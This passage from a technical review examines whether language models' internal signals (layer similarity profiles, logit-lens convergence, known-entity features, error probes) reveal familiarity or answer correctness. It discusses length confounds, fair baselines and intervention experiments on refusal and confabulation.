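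Length could affect Bu and colleagues' score through the attention weights, which they use without rescaling. If the sum covers only the answer's tokens, the weights add up to the answer's share of attention. With a 300-token prompt and evenly spread attention, this share is about 3% for a 10-token answer and 12% for a 40-token one. If the token scores are all close to 0.5, as in the invented example, the longer answer would score nearly four times as high and so look more confident. ROUGE-L favours shorter answers, so this effect alone could not have produced the high AUROCs, but it would make scores hard to compare between questions with long and short prompts.

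Answer length can affect Chain-of-Embedding scores because the method averages hidden states over tokens. Suppose each token's step from one layer to the next combines a part of size 1 that all tokens share with an individual part of size 10 in a random direction. The individual parts largely cancel in a long answer, so the average step has a size of about 2.2 for 25 tokens and 1.1 for 400. CoE-C uses these step sizes without scaling them, so it would tend to give longer answers lower scores. Wang and colleagues' main comparison does not match correct and wrong answers by length, so some of CoE-C's success could come from differences in length.

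The three measures that Vilas and colleagues prefer also depend on length. One adds up the movement over all segments, so it grows with the number of segments. Another divides the overall movement by the number of segments. The third is the average cosine between each step and the direction of the overall movement. If the steps were equally long and at right angles to one another, this cosine would be 0.5 for four steps and 0.25 for 16, whether the working was right or wrong.

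Internal signals may still add information that answer length does not provide. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) predicts wrong answers from changes across layers and reports that adding the token count consistently improved the results, which suggests that the two are not interchangeable. To show how much the hidden states contribute, a researcher would need to add the internal signal to a predictor based on length, or test on answers of similar length.

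### Do correct answers converge early?

Bu and colleagues describe confident answers as settling early and directly, whereas Wang and colleagues describe correct ones as taking a detour. Both associate correct answers with steadier directions, and their measures can agree even where their descriptions conflict. For example, if a hidden state moves from (1, 0) to (5, 0) and then to (2, 0), its path is seven times as long as the direct route, but its direction never changes, so its similarity to the final state is 1 throughout.

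Bu and colleagues' explanation conflicts more strongly with their own formula, which gives higher scores to tokens that converge late. Other studies have tested more directly whether correct answers settle early, mostly by tracking predictions instead of similarity profiles.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, so answer length cannot affect the result. They tested five models on 11 datasets, some in several versions, using a logit lens with a learned translation step. For each question, they found the layer after which the model's preferred letter no longer changed.

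Correct and wrong answers settled at similar layers, and their probabilities rose sharply at almost the same depth. Wrong answers settled slightly later on average. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and question set, but below 0.3 in 58 of them and never above 0.49. This weakly supports the idea that correct answers settle early. In two of the models, the gap between correct and wrong answers was significantly larger on the question sets the model was better at.

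Long mathematical answers show the opposite pattern. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tokens whose logit-lens prediction first came close to the final one in roughly the last 15% of layers. They tested eight versions of reasoning models on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, with 25 answers to each question. They sorted the answers into five equal groups by this share and correlated the share with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.69, so answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often correct.

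A correlation over five groups can make a weak relationship look strong. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54% in equal steps, the correlation could be perfect even though the share would barely help a user judge a particular answer. Simply preferring shorter answers also gave an average correlation of 0.59.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-OSS-120B using layer-to-final similarity, counting a token as late if its similarity first reached 0.5 at or after layer 31 of 36. The correlation with accuracy was 0.63 on one set of competition problems and 0.17 on another, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 using the logit lens. To the extent that similarity gave any signal, late convergence was again associated with correct answers.

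The kinds of words in an answer could help explain the difference from Kim and colleagues' result. In a plot from Chen and colleagues, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. A concise solution full of calculations would therefore have a larger share of late-settling tokens than a rambling one. In two answers to the same geometry problem, the correct one had 3,725 tokens, 19% of them late. The wrong one had 27,724 tokens, 13.9% of them late, and much of it restarted the problem in words.

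Question difficulty is another possible cause. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) warns that a predictor trained on many different questions may learn which questions are hard instead of which answers are good. A fixed score could also reflect difficulty if easy questions produce a different mixture of words. Such a score could still flag likely errors, but it would not help choose between two answers to the same question.

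Chen and colleagues tested that choice. For each question they generated 48 answers, kept the half whose first 50 tokens included the most late-settling ones, and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME competition, this vote was 94.7% accurate, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48. The exam has 30 questions, so the gain is less than one question, but the method used about half as much computation. On another competition, the two votes were equally accurate.

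## Checking the signal against simpler and more direct measures

A similarity profile may distinguish correct answers from wrong ones only because correct answers tend to be short, use common words or have high token probabilities. All three are easier to measure than a profile, since the model already outputs the probabilities and a few lines of code can count tokens and look up word frequencies. A profile is worth computing only if adding it to these measures distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones more accurately.

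### A test of added value

The test begins with a baseline that leaves the profile out. Suppose the aim is to predict whether an answer is correct. For each answer, the researcher records the average log-probability of its tokens, the number of tokens, and the average log frequency of its words in a large collection of text. Logistic regression then finds the weights in

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ · probability + b₂ · length + b₃ · frequency

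where p is the estimated chance that the answer is correct. The same equation works for familiarity if the three numbers describe the input and p is the chance that the input is familiar.

The next step is to add the similarity profile to the equation and fit it again on the same training examples. Similarities in neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so a few summaries are safer than the full set of values. Three averages of the standardised deviation Z, one each for the early, middle and late layers, would be enough.

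The researcher then computes the AUROC of both versions on topics that are not in the training examples. If the training questions are about films and cities, the test questions might be about athletes and songs. The gain is the AUROC with the profile minus the AUROC without it.

The whole procedure should then be repeated on a second language model, using the same summaries. The weights need refitting because the curves differ in shape between models, but choosing new summaries for each model would make a lucky result more likely.

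Both AUROCs come from the same examples, so the confidence interval should describe the difference between them. One way to get this interval is to draw a random sample of the test topics, allowing repeats, compute the difference on that sample, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Each draw should take whole topics because questions about the same film are not independent tests. A difference of 0.012 with an interval from −0.006 to 0.030 would be compatible with no difference.

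The regression can adjust only for measured variables, so the groups should still match in genre and date. It also assumes a simple relationship between length and correctness, so matching the groups by length is a useful second check.

### An invented example

Suppose the baseline score is 1.2 standard deviations higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and a score based on the profile is 1.0 standard deviations higher. Both scores follow bell curves with the same spread in each group. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores within each group. The best weighted sum of them separates the groups by d standard deviations, where

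d² = (1.2² + 1.0² − 2ρ · 1.2 · 1.0) / (1 − ρ²)

and the AUROC is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d/√2. The table gives the results for two values of ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Baseline alone | Profile alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.802 | 0.760 | 0.802 |
| 0.2 | 0.802 | 0.760 | 0.844 |

The profile alone has a respectable AUROC of 0.760 in both rows, but when its correlation with the baseline is 0.8, adding it to the baseline raises the AUROC by less than 0.001. Among answers with the same baseline score, correct ones then score only 0.04 standard deviations higher on the profile than incorrect ones (1.0 − 0.8 × 1.2). With a correlation of 0.2, that difference is 0.76.

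Real internal signals can shrink in a similar way. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each token. On the smallest GPT-2, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.549 with the token's loss. Adjusting for the model's highest token probability and the length of the hidden state reduced the correlation to 0.282, and adjusting for the entropy of the prediction as well reduced it to 0.196. Across 13 models, the first adjustment removed 58% of the correlation on average.

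Carmichael also tested four simple statistics, including the length of the hidden state and the entropy of its entries. None kept a useful positive correlation after the adjustment, when the values ranged from −0.110 to −0.002. Like these statistics, a similarity profile is computed from hidden states by a fixed formula, but it was not one of the four tested.

### Choosing a fair baseline

High accuracy can mean little if a trivial baseline scores almost as well. *LLM Microscope* used logit-lens features from every layer to predict whether answers to TriviaQA questions were correct. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier was right 77.4% of the time, but always guessing "correct" would have scored 73.5%. For Llama 2 13B, the gap was much larger, 77.9% against 59.1%. The features included the probability of the generated token at each layer, so some of this accuracy may come from ordinary output confidence.

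In *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) reports that a score based on the logit lens beat output confidence at identifying correct next-token predictions, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.778. However, the score depends on the correct token's rank at each layer, so it can't be computed when a model is writing new text and the correct token is unknown. The most heavily weighted feature is the share of layers in which the correct token ranks in the top ten, which comes close to measuring the outcome itself. Rathi also fitted the weights on the full collection of text, leaving no held-out examples for the test.

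Tests with invented names need a baseline for spelling and word frequency. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared questions about real things with questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The length of the name's embedding vector alone separated them with 83% accuracy. This vector exists before the first layer runs, so an internal signal with 83% accuracy on those questions would not show that later layers recognise the name.

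Better-chosen invented names can make such clues less useful. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models sets of statements about either familiar fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom, or newly invented ones. They gave some of the invented names letter patterns like those of the fictional names, and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the tokens. Statements about the invented things generally made models abandon more true beliefs, and the researchers concluded that spelling alone could not explain the difference.

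### Known-entity features

Some researchers look for a specific part of the hidden state that represents recognition, then change it to see what happens. The best-known example is the set of directions that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. Each direction belongs to one feature of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Shaheen and Mendelson also used.

For each feature, the researchers calculated the share of known names that activated it, minus the share of unknown names that did. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types. A feature that scored 0.9 on three types but 0.1 on songs would lose to one that scored 0.5 on all four. They searched for "unknown" features in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. To avoid features that respond to text in general, they excluded any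 that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

They then added a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

h ← h + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength. Besides the refusals described earlier, this also led the model to answer when it should have declined. The chat model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" direction. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction.

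The "unknown" direction also affected how the model retrieved facts. Certain attention heads normally copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the direction made these heads give less weight to the entity's name, even for known entities.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for known people and known answers suppress them. The name Michael Jordan triggers this suppression, so the model answers that he plays basketball. The "can't answer" features stay active for the unknown name Michael Batkin, so the model replies that it can find no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

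The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse to answer. The model apparently recognised the name but lacked the answer, so a measure of familiarity would have been misleading as a confidence score.

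### What an intervention adds to a correlation

A correlation with familiarity comes from comparing different texts, which may also differ in length, genre or date. An intervention changes the hidden state but keeps the text the same, so those differences cannot explain a change in the model's answer. Controlled exposure also keeps the text the same, but changes the model's training instead of its hidden state.

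An intervention can also show whether a signal affects the model's behaviour. A profile might track familiarity accurately and still be a by-product that no later layer uses. Intervening on a profile would be difficult, because it summarises many states at once and changing a middle state usually changes the final state too.

But a very large push could affect the answer in ways that have little to do with normal recognition. Ferrando and colleagues used a push about twice as long as the hidden state. The Claude experiments also needed strengths well above those that occur naturally, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

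### Later tests of the features

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this possibility on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first reproduced the original findings. The "known" feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the "unknown" feature did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions about unknown entities that went unanswered from 33% to 79%.

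Setting the "unknown" feature to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its usual range, raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Raising the feature at the same token to the level that the original steering produced added 12 points.

Another test swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. The model declined to answer questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the "unknown" feature's value into the questions about known entities reproduced about 12% of this gap, or roughly three points. Copying values the other way removed about 7% of it. For the "known" feature, the corresponding figures were 5% and 20%. The intervals for all four estimates included zero.

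An experiment with alternative names showed that the hidden state contains the relevant information. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the "known" feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

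Che and Li also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from unknown to known names reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but the reverse swap removed only 7%. A direction defined the same way had quite different effects in Gemma, where the first swap reproduced 27% of the gap and the reverse removed 61%. Che and Li suggest that other parts of the model may compensate when the direction's value changes.

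Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting invented names and changing the model's behaviour. A trained probe separated their real and invented entities perfectly from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B onwards. But the direction between the two groups' average states was almost at right angles to the direction that produces refusals (cosine −0.06). Adding the first direction made the model refuse less and invent more.

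*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looked for a feature that marks made-up answers and did not find one. The main refusal feature was active on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers. This does not rule out a marker, because the features captured only about half the variance in the hidden states.

Given these results, known-entity features are still useful detectors, at least for named things. But the results do not show that the model relies on any single feature when deciding whether to answer.

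### Trained probes for errors

A probe can be trained on labelled examples without an interpretable feature. Carmichael designed one to find errors that output confidence misses. For each token of Wikipedia text, a regression predicted the model's loss from the highest probability the model gave any token and the length of its hidden state. The probe then learned to tell from a single layer, usually in the middle of the network, whether the actual loss was higher than predicted. No one had to label the text by hand, because the text already contains the next token needed to calculate the loss.

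The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after adjusting for the same two quantities. Carmichael regards values of 0.15 or less as too weak to count as a signal.

| Model | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 |

Size does not explain the pattern, and neither does the overall design, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads. Trying more flexible probes and other layers did not recover the signal in Llama 3.2 3B.

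The Pythia models give a cleaner comparison because their training was so similar. The correlation was about 0.10 in all three models with 24 layers and 16 heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. In one of the three, Pythia-1.4B, the correlation was about 0.3 early in training and later fell to about 0.10, even as the model's predictions kept improving. Carmichael attributes the drop to the combination of architecture and training. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count.

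On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, probes with too little training data gave nearly the same low correlation each time, and the signal appeared only with more data. This shows that a narrow confidence interval can mislead, and it is a good reason to run the added-value test on a second model.

The practical benefit looks smaller than the correlations suggest. Carmichael flagged 20% of tokens using output confidence and 20% using the probe, and counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. On GPT-2, the errors that only the probe flagged made up 14.4% of all errors. Flagging a random 20% of tokens instead of using the probe would have given 13.0%. If confidence catches 35% of the errors, a random fifth of the tokens will include about a fifth of the other 65%, which is 13%. On Llama 3.2 3B, where the signal is almost absent, the probe's figure was still 11.6%.

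The same problem affects the results on question answering. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of a set of medical exam questions wrong, and 13.4% of those errors were flagged only by the probe. If every question that confidence flagged was wrong, confidence caught half the errors, and random flags in place of the probe's would have caught another 10%. If confidence did no better than chance, random flags would have caught another 16%. The probe's 13.4% falls between these two figures, so it doesn't show on its own that the probe helped.

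The probe also failed to detect confident wrong answers, which are the hardest errors to notice. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for these errors was between 0.50 and 0.57 in three models.

### Truth as a Trajectory

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on changes between layers instead of a single layer's state. They gave a model a question together with one candidate answer and recorded the update h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ) for every token and layer. The classifier, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence step by step), then used these updates to predict whether the answer was correct.

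The simpler measures tried first included the size of each update, the angle between successive updates and the total distance travelled. Update size worked best on Llama-3.1-8B, but no measure was reliable across datasets, and results on Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent. These findings match the uneven results of Chain-of-Embedding and suggest that a formula chosen in advance makes poor use of information from many layers.

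The LSTM did better. The researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on eight others. The table compares its average accuracy on those eight for Llama-3.1-8B with that of a linear probe on the middle layer and that of the same LSTM given the hidden states themselves.

| Training set | Linear probe | LSTM on hidden states | LSTM on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
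| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Following the states across layers and tokens clearly helped. The evidence that changes in the states work better than the states themselves is weaker, because the changes did better on only one of the three training sets.

After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the LSTM was 96.9% accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It reached only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself, and this difference is hard to explain. Excluding BoolQ from the average reduces the LSTM's advantage over the linear probe for ARC-Challenge from 8.8 to 4.2 percentage points.

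Damirchi and colleagues say that the method consistently outperforms the language model's own answers, even when the model is given worked examples first. But with such examples the model averaged 75.7% across the nine sets, and only three of the eight training sets produced an LSTM that beat this average. The model did have the advantage of being given all the possible answers at once. Neither comparison measures how much the LSTM would add to the model's token probabilities. The LSTM also takes one step per token and layer, so it could learn to use the length of an answer.

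### Which signal for which purpose

The best measure depends on what the researcher means by "recognise" and what they can access. The table leaves out combinations of signals, which may work better than any single signal.

| Target | Signal | Access needed | Labels needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Known-entity feature or trained probe | Hidden states | Names sorted by whether the model knows facts about them | Covers only named things and may respond to spelling |
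| Familiar input | Classifier on similarity profiles | Hidden states from every layer | Familiar and unfamiliar texts | May learn genre or date |
| Memorised text | Word-for-word completion | Generated text | None, but similar unseen text for comparison | Predictable text also passes |
| Contaminated item | Classifier on logit-lens predictions | Hidden states and output layer | Contaminated and clean questions | May identify the benchmark instead |
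| Out-of-distribution input | Distance from reference examples | Hidden states | Reference examples only | May follow length, or rank unusual inputs as normal |
| Confidence in an answer | Token probability | Output probabilities | None | Misses confident errors |
| Confidence in an answer | Semantic entropy | Several answers to each question | None | Slow, and misses errors that the model repeats |
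| Confidence in an answer | Similarity profile of each generated token | Hidden states and attention weights | None | May reward late convergence or depend on length |
| Confidence in an answer | Trained probe on one layer | Hidden states | Text with known next tokens, or marked answers | The signal is nearly absent in some models |
| Confidence in an answer | Classifier on changes across layers | Hidden states for every token and layer | Marked answers | Works unevenly on new kinds of question |
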